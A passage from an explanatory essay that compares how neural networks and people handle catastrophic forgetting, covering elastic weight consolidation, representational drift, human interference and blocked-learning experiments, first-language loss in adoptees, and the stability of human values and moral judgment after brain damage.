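The first term on the right is B's ordinary loss with the sign reversed. The last doesn't depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. The middle term, which describes how probable each setting of the weights is given A's data, therefore contains all the information about A that training needs. If we could compute it exactly, we could delete A's data and still train the network on B as if we had both datasets.

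No one can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it. After training on A, the weights are at a solution, θ*, where the slope is zero. Close to that point, what matters is how sharply A's loss curves:

−log *p*(θ | A) ≈ constant + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

H is the curvature matrix that also predicts forgetting. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. It estimates these numbers, *F*ᵢ, from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to each weight. The Fisher information matches the curvature near a solution and requires only gradients to calculate.

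While learning B, the network then minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to task A. Strict Bayesian updating would set λ to 1, but in practice engineers adjust it to set how much the old task counts.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding all the weights equally firmly to their old values reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than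 with ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

A harder test used ten Atari video games, with a score of 1 for each game played at human level or better. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, a single network learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. The system also replayed recent experience from each game and kept a few weights specific to each one, both of which helped.

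The researchers then tested whether *F* identified the weights that mattered by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. The noise did less damage when they steered it away from the weights that were important according to *F*, so *F* was at least partly right. But changes that should have had no effect according to *F* did as much harm as changes that should have had a small effect, which suggests that EWC left some important weights without enough protection.

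### What the diagonal leaves out

The network with two weights shows what EWC loses by discarding the rest of the matrix. After task A, both weights are 0.5. Task A needs them to add up to 1, and task B needs *w*₁ to be 0. Every entry of A's curvature matrix is 1, so *F*₁ and *F*₂ are both 1. EWC therefore minimizes

½*w*₁² + (λ/2)[(*w*₁ − 0.5)² + (*w*₂ − 0.5)²].

Nothing here pushes *w*₂ away from 0.5. B doesn't use it, and the penalty holds it where it is. The other weight settles at

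*w*₁ = 0.5λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, *w*₁ is 0.25. The network's output is then 0.75 on A, where it should be 1, and 0.25 on B, where it should be 0. With λ = 9, the outputs are 0.95 and 0.45. The two errors always add up to 0.5, so λ can only shift error from one task to the other.

The full matrix gives the penalty (λ/2)(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², which is A's loss multiplied by λ. For any λ above zero, training now ends at (0, 1), which solves both tasks. The network does as well as it would with interleaved learning, although it never sees A's data again.

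The diagonal shows that each weight matters to A, but not that a change in one can offset a change in the other. If *w*₁ falls by 0.5 and *w*₂ rises by 0.5, A's loss stays at zero, but the diagonal predicts a loss of 0.25. If both fall by 0.5, A's loss rises to 0.5, but the diagonal still predicts 0.25. EWC therefore penalizes harmless changes like the first, and doesn't penalize some harmful ones, like the second, enough.

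How much this matters depends on the tasks. If A had depended only on *w*₂, the diagonal would have been exact, and B could have used *w*₁ freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared tasks with very different pixel orders and found that the network used largely separate weights for them in its early layers but shared weights near the output.

Methods that protect directions avoid this problem without storing the full matrix. In the two-weight network, such a method could store A's input, (1, 1), and remove the part of each later update that points in that direction. Each step on B would then raise *w*₂ by as much as it lowered *w*₁, and the network would move straight to (0, 1). Kim and Choi's DeltaHippo is similar, but it shrinks updates in the stored directions instead of removing them.

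### Could a real synapse do this?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that the success of EWC is some evidence that brains learn in a similar way. This evidence is weak, because a method can work well in a computer even if a brain could not use it. Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to see how a synapse could calculate the Fisher information, which EWC does in a separate phase after each task.

Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke helped to develop, is an alternative to EWC. During training, the method keeps a running total of how much each weight's changes have reduced the loss. At the end of the task, it divides this total by the square of the weight's overall change to get the weight's importance, which replaces *F* in the penalty. A synapse could in principle keep this total itself if it had some internal state to store it. On a simple digit test, synaptic intelligence reduced forgetting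 about as much as EWC.

But it shares the limitation of the diagonal. When the two-weight network learns task A from (0, 0), the loss falls from 0.5 to 0, and each weight gets half the credit, 0.25. Each weight also moves by 0.5. Dividing its credit by the square of that distance, 0.25, gives an importance of 1, as in EWC, so training on B ends at the same compromise.

Both methods also need a signal when one task ends and the next begins. Brains get no such signal, and the cascade and Benna–Fusi models don't need one. Zenke and Laborieux say that the cascade model has had limited success in deep networks, perhaps because real training data break its assumptions of balanced changes and unrelated memories. Laborieux and colleagues adapted the idea in 2021 for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. During training, each weight has a hidden number, and the larger that number grows, the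 more the method resists changes that would reverse the weight's sign. These networks learned a series of shuffled-digit tasks about as well as with EWC, without any signal that the task had changed.

### Stable behaviour from changing neurons

EWC protects old learning by keeping important weights near their old values. Brains may not always do the equivalent. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that recorded the same neurons for weeks or months. In many of these studies, individual neurons gradually changed what they responded to, although the animals' surroundings and behaviour stayed the same. Researchers have found this change, called representational drift, in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and people.

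The two-weight network roughly illustrates how this is possible, since its weights can drift from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) without changing its output on task A. Similarly, the information carried by a large group of neurons can stay fairly stable while individual neurons change roles. So even if a person's behaviour stays the same for many years, the synapses behind it may have changed.

Drift isn't universal. Bats flying fixed routes have very stable maps of space, and some neurons in monkeys respond to the same faces for months. Drift is fastest in the hippocampus and slower in areas that handle the senses and movement. This makes drift easier to reconcile with the work on spines, since the skill that Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues disrupted depended on the motor cortex. Lasting synapses could matter more for a practised movement than for a memory of a place. But the factors that determine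 how long spines last are only partly understood, according to *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*.

van der Veldt and colleagues argue that penalties like EWC's work against drift, because they hold the important weights still. Replay allows it. If an early layer changes how it represents an old task, practising that task lets the later layers adjust. They suggest that brains may likewise maintain old abilities by continually correcting them. In their view drift is a by-product of this process, and they see no reason to think that it prevents forgetting.

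If learning new things causes drift, new tasks should speed it up. A study of artificial networks found this effect, but in mice, exposure to new environments slowed the drift of an older representation. The mouse study had no task with a clear measure of performance, so it can't show whether the animals remembered the old environment equally well throughout.

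## Do people escape the interference that networks suffer?

Theories of replay and synaptic consolidation are meant to explain why people keep old learning that networks lose. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French wrote that new learning rarely erases old learning completely in natural cognitive systems. How well this holds for people depends on what they learn and how researchers test them.

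### How one word list disturbs another

Retroactive interference is the harm that new learning does to older memories. Psychologists usually measure it with word pairs, as in the experiments on sleep. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* explains that people recall fewer partners from the first list when a second list gives the same cue words new partners than when its pairs are entirely new.

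Interference usually causes only partial loss in people. The largest loss in the sleep experiments was 41 percentage points, much less than the near-total loss in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

The effect can also be short-lived. Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, tested people either immediately after the second list or a day later. On the immediate test, the odds of recalling an old partner were half as high if the second list had paired its cue with a new partner. For someone who recalled 60% of the unaffected pairs, that would mean recalling about 43% of the affected ones. After a day, the difference was not significant. Recall was lower overall by then, so the lost pairs had not necessarily come back.

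In another of their experiments, some people had to point out each changed pair as they studied the second list and type the old partner. A day later, they remembered the old partners of changed pairs better than unaffected pairs. The new list had prompted them to practise the old one, which is a small-scale version of interleaved learning. A standard network practises old pairs only if someone supplies them.

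Similarity between old and new material can also help people remember the old. Cox and colleagues recount that when Barnes and Underwood used new partners close in meaning to the old ones, people recalled the old partners better than usual, and most said they had linked all three words. *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* also reports a benefit from related material, in experiments where 1,000 people studied pairs such as "sick" and "push", followed by "sick" and "shove".

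Psychologists disagree about whether interference destroys a memory or makes it harder to retrieve. *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates* (Greeno, James and DaPolito, 1971) attributes most forgetting to interference with retrieval. But if the old and new partners of an item only competed with each other, people's errors should mostly consist of giving the new partner. Melton and Irwin found in an early experiment that such errors accounted for only a small part of the interference, which suggests that people had also unlearned some of the old pairs.

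### The same task for people and networks

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that was new to both people and networks so they could compare the two fairly.

Volunteers learned where six imaginary plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. In task A, each plant's winter position was a fixed angle from its summer position, say 120° clockwise. On each trial a volunteer marked the summer position, saw the right answer, and then marked the winter position. Someone who had worked out the rule could calculate the winter position without memorizing it.

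After 120 trials, task B began with six new plants, though nobody told the volunteers that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for 103 people (the Same group), shifted by 30° for 101 (Near) and by 180° for another 101 (Far). After 120 more trials, the volunteers went back to the plants from task A. They no longer got feedback on winter positions, so their answers showed which rule they were using. Each volunteer was matched with a network that learned from the same plants in the same order.

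Both people and networks did better at the start of task B when its rule was closer to task A's. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, since applying task A's rule to task B produces an error of 30° in the Near group and 180° in the Far group. The return to task A was more informative. The Near networks used task B's rule with a probability of 1.0, so they had completely lost the original rule, while the Far networks showed no interference.

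People showed the same pattern much more weakly. The probability of using the new rule was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31). Of the 80 people analysed in the Near group, 38 mainly used the new rule after returning to task A, and the other 42 went back to the old one.

This analysis left out 21 people in the Near group who kept using the old rule throughout task B. They kept the old rule because they didn't learn the new one, whereas every network learned both. If they are counted, 38% of the Near group switched, rather than 47.5%.

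### Why similar rules collide

The networks were simple enough to show where the damage came from. Each plant had its own input, so training on task B couldn't change the first-layer weights of task A's plants. But all the plants shared the second layer, which turned the network's internal activity into positions on the ring. In the Near condition, the network reused the directions of activity it had developed for task A and adjusted the rule they encoded, so it applied the new angle to task A's plants as well.

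The geometry of the answers helps to explain why this didn't happen in the Far condition. For a plant with summer angle *s* and rule *r*, the network had to produce four coordinates:

(cos *s*, sin *s*, cos(*s* + *r*), sin(*s* + *r*)).

If the rule shifts by δ and the summer position stays the same, the cosine between the old and new answers is (1 + cos δ)/2, which is 1 for the Same condition, 0.93 for Near and 0 for Far. The Near answers point in almost the same direction as the old ones, so the networks can get close to them by reusing what they have already learned. The Far answers are perpendicular to the old ones. The networks learned them more slowly, in a separate set of directions, and left the old rule intact.

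A shift of 180° is therefore a special case. A shift of 90° would give a cosine of 0.5, and Holton and colleagues didn't test anything between 30° and 180°. Their result shows that perpendicular tasks can coexist in such a network, but tasks that differ in other ways may still interfere.

### Lumpers and splitters

The people in the Near group fell into two clusters. Holton and colleagues call those who applied the new rule to the old plants "lumpers" and those who returned to the old rule "splitters".

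Changing the size of a network's starting weights reproduced much of the difference. Small starting weights lead to "rich" learning, in which the network builds a compact internal representation of the rule that all the plants share. Large ones lead to "lazy" learning, in which the network relies on the random patterns it started with, which already distinguish the plants but don't reflect the rule.

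| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when task B began | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position was never shown | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on summer positions | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Probability of using the new rule on return to task A | Low by definition | High by definition | 0.20 | 1.0 |

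An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would give 0.5. The lumpers were better at applying the rule to new cases, but the splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions, which could not be worked out from a rule. Splitters also remembered more often whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% against 76%). The two groups didn't differ simply in how much attention they paid.

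The splitters escaped interference and kept the old rule, but they generalized poorly. Holton and colleagues also simulated replay, elastic weight consolidation and networks with separate modules, but none of these reproduced that pattern. The experiment took about 35 minutes, probably too little time for consolidation to have much effect. At least over that period, some people seem to avoid interference because of how they represent the material from the start.

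The match with lazy networks is only in behaviour. Nobody recorded the volunteers' brain activity, and no known feature of a brain corresponds to the size of a network's starting weights. It is also unclear whether someone who splits in this task would split in another.

### Learning one thing at a time

Standard networks need interleaved training to learn conflicting tasks, but people sometimes do better without it. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues had about 200 people learn by trial and error which trees to plant in each of two gardens. In one garden success depended on how leafy a tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some people did 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other. Others switched gardens every 20 trials, every two trials, or at random.

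Everyone then took a test that mixed the gardens at random, with new trees and no feedback. The people who had learned in two long blocks scored best overall, beating those who had trained on randomly mixed gardens by about half a standard deviation, even though the latter had practised under the conditions of the test. The blocked group also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, despite seeing only one change in training.

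The errors suggest why. After mixed training, people were more inclined to use one compromise rule for both gardens, planting trees that were both leafy and branchy. This rule works for many trees but fails for a leafy tree with few branches. After blocked training, people kept the two rules more separate.

Image networks trained on the same task did the reverse. They quickly reached top performance with mixed training, but with blocked training their performance fell to chance after each switch. The two rules were perpendicular here as well, yet these networks forgot and Holton and colleagues' Far networks didn't. One likely reason is that the same kinds of tree appeared in both gardens and often needed opposite answers, whereas task B on the ring used entirely new plants.

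Prior knowledge also mattered. In a second experiment, people who already tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training. Flesch and colleagues gave a network similar prior knowledge by first training it to compress pictures of trees into two numbers. This reduced the network's forgetting but did not eliminate it.

### A network that switches between tasks

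A network could avoid this conflict by using the picture of the garden to select which rule to apply. But during a long block the garden never changes, so ordinary training doesn't teach the network to use it. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) proposed two changes that make a network behave more like the volunteers.

One is context gating, in which a signal for the current task turns some hidden units on and others off. Suppose a tree gives a hidden unit an input of 0.6, the north garden signal adds 1 and the south garden signal subtracts 1. The total is 1.6 in the north and −0.4 in the south. The unit outputs zero when its total is negative, so it is off in the south. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights into or out of a unit that is off, so learning about the south garden doesn't change what this unit contributes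 in the north.

Earlier modellers had usually set such gates by hand. This network learned them by following each ordinary training step with a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The Hebbian step linked each task's signal to the hidden units that carried the relevant information. In simulations with simplified images, the network could then learn a second task without getting worse at the first.

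The other change explains why mixing hurts. The task signal is "sluggish", meaning that it carries over from earlier trials:

signal now = α × (previous signal) + (1 − α) × (current task).

When two tasks alternate and α = 0.5, the signal settles at two-thirds for the current task and one-third for the other, so the gates never fully open or close. In a long block of one task, the signal for that task approaches 1.

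With both changes, the network reproduced the volunteers' advantage from blocked training and their main patterns of error. Context gating is therefore a plausible explanation of the tree experiment, but it depends on a clear signal for each task and a careful balance between the two kinds of learning. The network also forgot more of the first task when the researchers made the blocks longer, so context gating would need support from other mechanisms to protect a memory through years of other learning.

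### How reliable is the benefit of blocks?

The advantage of blocked training depends heavily on the task. When Flesch and colleagues rotated the tree rules by 45°, so that people couldn't easily put them into words, blocked training no longer led to higher test scores, though it still helped people separate the rules.

Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, taught people three ways of classifying insects, either in blocks or interleaved. In one experiment, the blocked group was ahead late in training, at 80% correct against the interleaved group's 67%, but on a mixed test they scored 75% and 73%. In the other experiment, which showed the insect before the task cue and used more meaningful labels, the blocked group stayed ahead. A night's sleep didn't improve accuracy in either experiment.

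Similarity between tasks complicates the comparison further. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) mixed two tasks in training and expected people to benefit when both had the same underlying structure. Instead, people whose tasks shared a structure got 60.4% correct, against 66.6% for people whose tasks had different structures, although the gap was no longer significant at the final test. Brain recordings suggested that people with matching structures represented the two tasks similarly at first and more distinctly with practice. In a related experiment, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that learning similar tasks in blocks helped, but only in one of the two orders.

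Outside these laboratory tasks, mixed practice often works well. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* cites benefits for sports, foreign languages and mathematics, but notes that teachers usually organize material into blocks. The safest conclusion is that people can tolerate blocked training. It gave no lasting advantage in Habibi and colleagues' experiment, but the blocked group still got 75% right on three tasks where guessing would give 50%.

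### When a first language disappears

All these experiments lasted between half an hour and two days. International adoption provides a much longer test, because a child may stop hearing one language and learn another in its place.

In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults who had been born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight, when children normally speak their language well. The adoptees did no better than French people who had never learned Korean at picking out Korean sentences or matching Korean words to their meanings. Brain scans showed no special response to Korean compared with other unfamiliar languages, so by these measures the adoptees had lost their first language.

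However, people who fail a test of recognition or recall may still retain some of what they learned. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a more sensitive measure called savings, the reduction in the time or practice needed to learn something again. If someone needs 20 rounds of practice to learn a list and later only 5 to relearn it, the savings are (20 − 5)/20, or 75%. A person could recall nothing from the list and still show large savings.

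Jiyoun Choi, Mirjam Broersma and Anne Cutler looked for this kind of trace in Korean adoptees in the Netherlands. They reported in 2017 that the adoptees were at first no better than Dutch speakers at telling apart three similar Korean consonants, but learned to do so faster, even if they had been adopted before they were six months old. Lara Pierce and colleagues had found another trace in 2014, in girls aged 9 to 17 who had been adopted from China by French-speaking families at about one year old. The girls no longer understood Chinese, but their brains responded to its tones much as Chinese speakers' brains did.

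These results are compatible with Pallier's. Pallier's team didn't test relearning, and its scans of a small group could have missed a weak trace. The later studies found that sensitivity to sounds had survived, which is far less than a usable vocabulary or grammar.

Even animals with both a hippocampus and a neocortex do not always relearn something faster for having learned it before. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Relearning 40 seconds took them as long as learning 8 had, as if nothing remained of the original training. Rats that had first learned both times together could later switch quickly between them. French points out that a simple network would behave almost the same way.

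We can't attribute the adoptees' loss to interference alone, because they stopped using their first language as they learned the new one. Age also seems to matter. In a 2009 review, Emanuel Bylund concluded that at around age 12, people become much less prone to losing a first language. This could be because their brains have become harder to change, because they have had more years of practice, or both.

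People's advantage over networks is therefore greatest when they can tell the old and new tasks apart and still use what they learned first. It shrinks when a new rule closely resembles an old one, as it did for nearly half of the Near group analysed. For a young child who loses all contact with a language, the advantage may be little more than a head start in relearning its sounds.

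## What keeps human values in place as people go on learning?

The Korean adoptees lost a language they no longer heard or spoke. Few adults lose contact with their values so completely, and most people seem to keep theirs through decades of learning. Panel studies measure how stable those values are by asking the same people the same questions over many years.

### How stable are values?

The longest records come from Germany. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed one panel of highly educated peace activists and another of the general population. They grouped Schwartz's ten values into four: self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), self-enhancement (power and achievement), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022),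 in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed Dutch people aged 16 to 84. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed Australians twice.

| Panel | People | Period | Time between the surveys compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German activists | 242 | 1999–2017 | About 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
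| German general population | 7,833 | 1990–2016 | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Dutch general population | 1,599 | 2008–2020 | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Australian adults | 2,875 | 2017–2019 | 2 years | 0.55 on average |

These correlations measure rank-order stability, or how well people keep their positions relative to one another. They are low for something that is supposed to last a lifetime, probably in large part because of noise. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation was 0.53 after one year and still 0.44 after twelve. If the loss in the first year had been real change that continued at the same rate, the correlation would have been close to zero by the end. If it was all noise, the underlying correlation over the next eleven years was about 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53). The first-year loss was probably part noise and part real change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in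 *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 for tests only six weeks apart, when few people's values can have changed much.

Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. It was lowest for Millennials (0.48) and highest for Baby Boomers (0.64), and a few people's rankings had almost reversed.

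In Australia, Lake and colleagues found that most of the 20 values in their survey were more stable among people who considered them important. They measured stability with a correlation that could be estimated at different levels of importance. For the value of controlling money and other resources, the correlation was 0.92 among people who cared about this a lot (around the 80th percentile) and 0.25 among those who cared little (around the 20th). Caring for family and friends was an exception, with a correlation of 0.50 at both levels. This exception matters because caring is closer to most people's idea of a conscience than wealth is. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push everyone to behave kindly, whatever they privately think is important.

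(Fewer than four in ten of the Australians who answered the first survey also completed the last. Those who stayed were older and cared less about excitement and achievement, so the results may not hold for more restless people.)

### When the average moves

Average ratings can shift even when rank order holds, and Smallenbroek and colleagues found that the averages shifted in both German panels. Over 18 years, the activists' average rating of conservation rose by half a point on a nine-point scale. Their rating of self-transcendence rose by 0.2, and their rating of self-enhancement fell by 0.2. Their rating of openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered.

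The general population changed more, relative to how widely people differed to begin with. Among those without higher education, openness to change fell by 0.43 on a four-point scale between the ages of about 21 and 45, or roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation. Most of the change came between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, though more slowly than before. This contradicts theorists such as Ronald Inglehart, who held that values settle by early adulthood.

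The conclusion is plausible, but the size of the shift depends partly on how the values were measured. The general survey measured "conservation" by the importance people gave to a happy partnership and having children, and "openness to change" by the importance they gave to travelling and fulfilling their potential. Parents would likely answer these questions differently at 45 than they had at 21. Also, only 22% of the participants provided data across the whole period, so the curves partly join some people's earlier years to other people's later years.

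Smallenbroek and colleagues also point out that over 40% of the variation in the activists' scores came from the same person answering differently at different times. But steady upward or downward trends accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variation. The remaining differences within individuals could be temporary change or measurement error.

In the Netherlands, average values changed mostly among the young. Millennials came to care more about benevolence, security and self-direction and less about power and stimulation, while the oldest generation hardly changed. Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered every survey, and such people may be unusual. Smallenbroek and Stanciu therefore reanalysed the panel with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, including many who had answered only once or a few times. They also found that individuals' values changed, and more so in younger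 adults.

Human values stay roughly stable as people go on learning. Most people keep recognizable priorities for a decade or more, but the priorities of young adults in particular keep changing. None of these panel studies measured how much people had learned between surveys, so they can't show whether people who learn more change their values more.

### What people with amnesia keep

If lasting values depended on the hippocampus, severe damage to it should disturb them. H.M., the most famous patient with such damage, seems to have kept his. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who described H.M. as courteous and altruistic, with "high moral standards with respect to right and wrong". When Corkin asked about his surgeon, H.M. said he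 was glad that what the surgeon had learned from him had helped others.

This is only an anecdote. Researchers never thoroughly tested how H.M. made decisions involving values, and Corkin's description doesn't compare him with how he was before the operation.

The evidence about personality traits is more systematic. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews several patients who could describe themselves accurately despite severe memory loss. One of them, D.B., could not recall any event from before or after the cardiac arrest that had damaged his brain. His ratings of his own traits still agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her no longer agreed with her ratings of herself.

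Another patient, K.C., lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, along with other tissue, in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He had been an outgoing thrill-seeker before the accident and was quiet and reserved afterwards. More than ten years later, his description of himself matched his mother's description of his new personality, not his old one. He had somehow learned what he was now like without being able to remember anything he had done since the accident.

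Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such patients work out the answer on the spot. For example, a patient deciding whether he is independent could imagine facing a problem and notice whether he feels inclined to solve it himself or ask for help. If this is right, the inclination has survived the loss of the memories. But nobody has tested the explanation on a patient whose personality had only just changed.

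K.C. shows that a person can know their own character accurately even after it has changed. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, instead described the personality she had before her illness, while her daughter and a caregiver saw a different one. A person's answers to a questionnaire about values could likewise stay the same for years while their conduct changed.

### Moral dilemmas after hippocampal damage

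Moral judgment is easier to test than lifelong conduct. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) compared five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after brain inflammation with 11 healthy men. Each man read 50 short scenarios and said what he would do.

In some scenarios the right answer was obvious. In one, a driver finds a man with badly injured legs and could leave him by the roadside to protect the car's leather seats. The patients rejected every such action, and the healthy men rejected nearly all of them.

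Other scenarios involve killing one person to save several. In one, a damaged submarine has too little oxygen for the whole crew to reach the surface, and the captain could save the others by shooting a sailor who is already dying. Agreeing to shoot is the utilitarian answer, which accepts harm to one person for a better overall result, while the deontological answer is to refuse because it treats the killing as wrong whatever its benefits. The healthy men gave the utilitarian answer 65% of the time and the patients 34%.

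Afterwards, most of the healthy men said they had pictured these scenes vividly and weighed their horror at killing against the lives it would save, while most of the patients said they had gone by gut feeling. McCormick and colleagues suggest that people with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine the rescued crew, so their aversion to the killing decides their answer. Measurements of sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, support part of this account. The dilemmas aroused the patients more than the healthy men, but so did a question about harvesting turnips, so the difference wasn't specifically moral.

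The patients' values may therefore have been unchanged. They could care about the crew as much as anyone and still struggle to imagine the crew's future. But nobody had given them the test before they fell ill, so their values may also have changed. Their relatives reported that they had become more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn.

Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, describe earlier results from amnesic patients as inconsistent, but their own patients were again less willing than healthy people to accept harm for a greater good. The one exception was a patient whose damage extended into the amygdala, which is important for emotion, on both sides of the brain. The researchers had expected the patients to answer differently from healthy people only when the question was worded personally, which should encourage people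 to imagine the scene. The wording made no difference, which counts somewhat against an explanation based on imagination.

The findings differ for amnesia with another cause. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* compared 20 healthy people with 20 who had this severe memory disorder, which usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. The patients' moral reasoning was less developed on dilemmas where most people tend to favour the utilitarian answer, but not significantly so on dilemmas where most people tend to reject it. Korsakoff's syndrome often impairs the frontal lobes as well, so memory loss may not explain the difference.

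### Damage to the frontal lobes

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can change a person's conduct while leaving most of their memory intact. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. Gage still recognized his family and remembered recent visitors. But his doctor wrote that friends found him "no longer Gage", and that he had gone from shrewd and persistent to irreverent and impatient.

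Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often know the social rules they break. In one experiment described in McCormick and colleagues' review, patients told strangers inappropriately personal things without embarrassment. When they later watched themselves on video, they were as embarrassed as anyone else would be. They still knew the norm, but it hadn't guided them while they were talking. So declarative memory alone is not enough to keep someone's behaviour in line with their values.

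Patients with vmPFC damage also tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, such as £5 today over £15 in a week. People with hippocampal damage usually choose as healthy people do. On dilemmas like the submarine one, vmPFC patients typically give more utilitarian answers than healthy people, while hippocampal patients tend to give less utilitarian ones.

The contrast between hippocampal and vmPFC damage is less clear than it sounds. McCormick and colleagues compared their five hippocampal patients with six vmPFC patients from an earlier study, who had given the utilitarian answer 71% of the time. That is well above the hippocampal patients' 34%, but only slightly above the 65% for the healthy men in the newer study. Brain injuries are also rarely confined to one region, and damage to either the hippocampus or the vmPFC can cut connections between them.

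The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia produces a related change more gradually. It damages the prefrontal cortex and reduces empathy and concern for social norms. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, reports that these patients judge actions mainly by their results. They often treat accidental harm as intentional and a failed attempt to harm someone as permissible. They have particular difficulty with scenarios that involve little moral conflict, like the one about the leather seats.

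Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, studied how such changes look to the family. They recruited 248 people, mostly spouses, through online support groups. Seventy-six were close to someone with frontotemporal dementia, 114 to someone with Alzheimer's disease, and 58 to someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. They rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS. The diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so overall severity doesn't explain the difference.

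Change in moral traits was the strongest predictor of whether patients no longer seemed themselves. With other symptoms held equal, a rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived change of identity. Language problems had a much weaker effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

This fits the idea that moral character doesn't depend mainly on memory for events, but it is evidence about how relatives see the patient. The same relative rated the patient's morals, memory and identity, so a wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may also judge his morals more harshly. People who feel that a patient's "true self" has survived may be right, or they may feel that way out of loyalty.

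This evidence also doesn't show that the vmPFC stores values. A person may need the region to act on values stored elsewhere, so damage to it could change their behavior while leaving those values intact.

### Why amnesia is an imperfect test

H.M.'s moral standards and D.B.'s self-knowledge suggest that people don't need continuing replay from a healthy hippocampus to keep their values. This is consistent with CLS theory, because the neocortex could have absorbed the values long before the damage.

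Values may still need protection from new learning. In CLS theory, the hippocampus takes in most new facts and events and also replays old ones, so severe damage to it removes much of the new learning that could overwrite values, along with the replay that would protect them. Similarly, a network that has learned task A and never trains on task B will keep A perfectly without replay.

The patients' social lives may also help keep their values in place, since someone who meets few new people and spends most of his time with those who have always known him has less reason to change his priorities. In *Memory as Social Glue*, Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) compared the social lives of K.C. and D.A., another man with amnesia, with those of healthy men. K.C. had made no new close friends in three decades, while the healthy men had averaged about five. D.A. had made one in two decades,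 while they had averaged about three. The healthy men varied so much that the difference wasn't significant. Four of K.C.'s five close relationships were with his immediate family.

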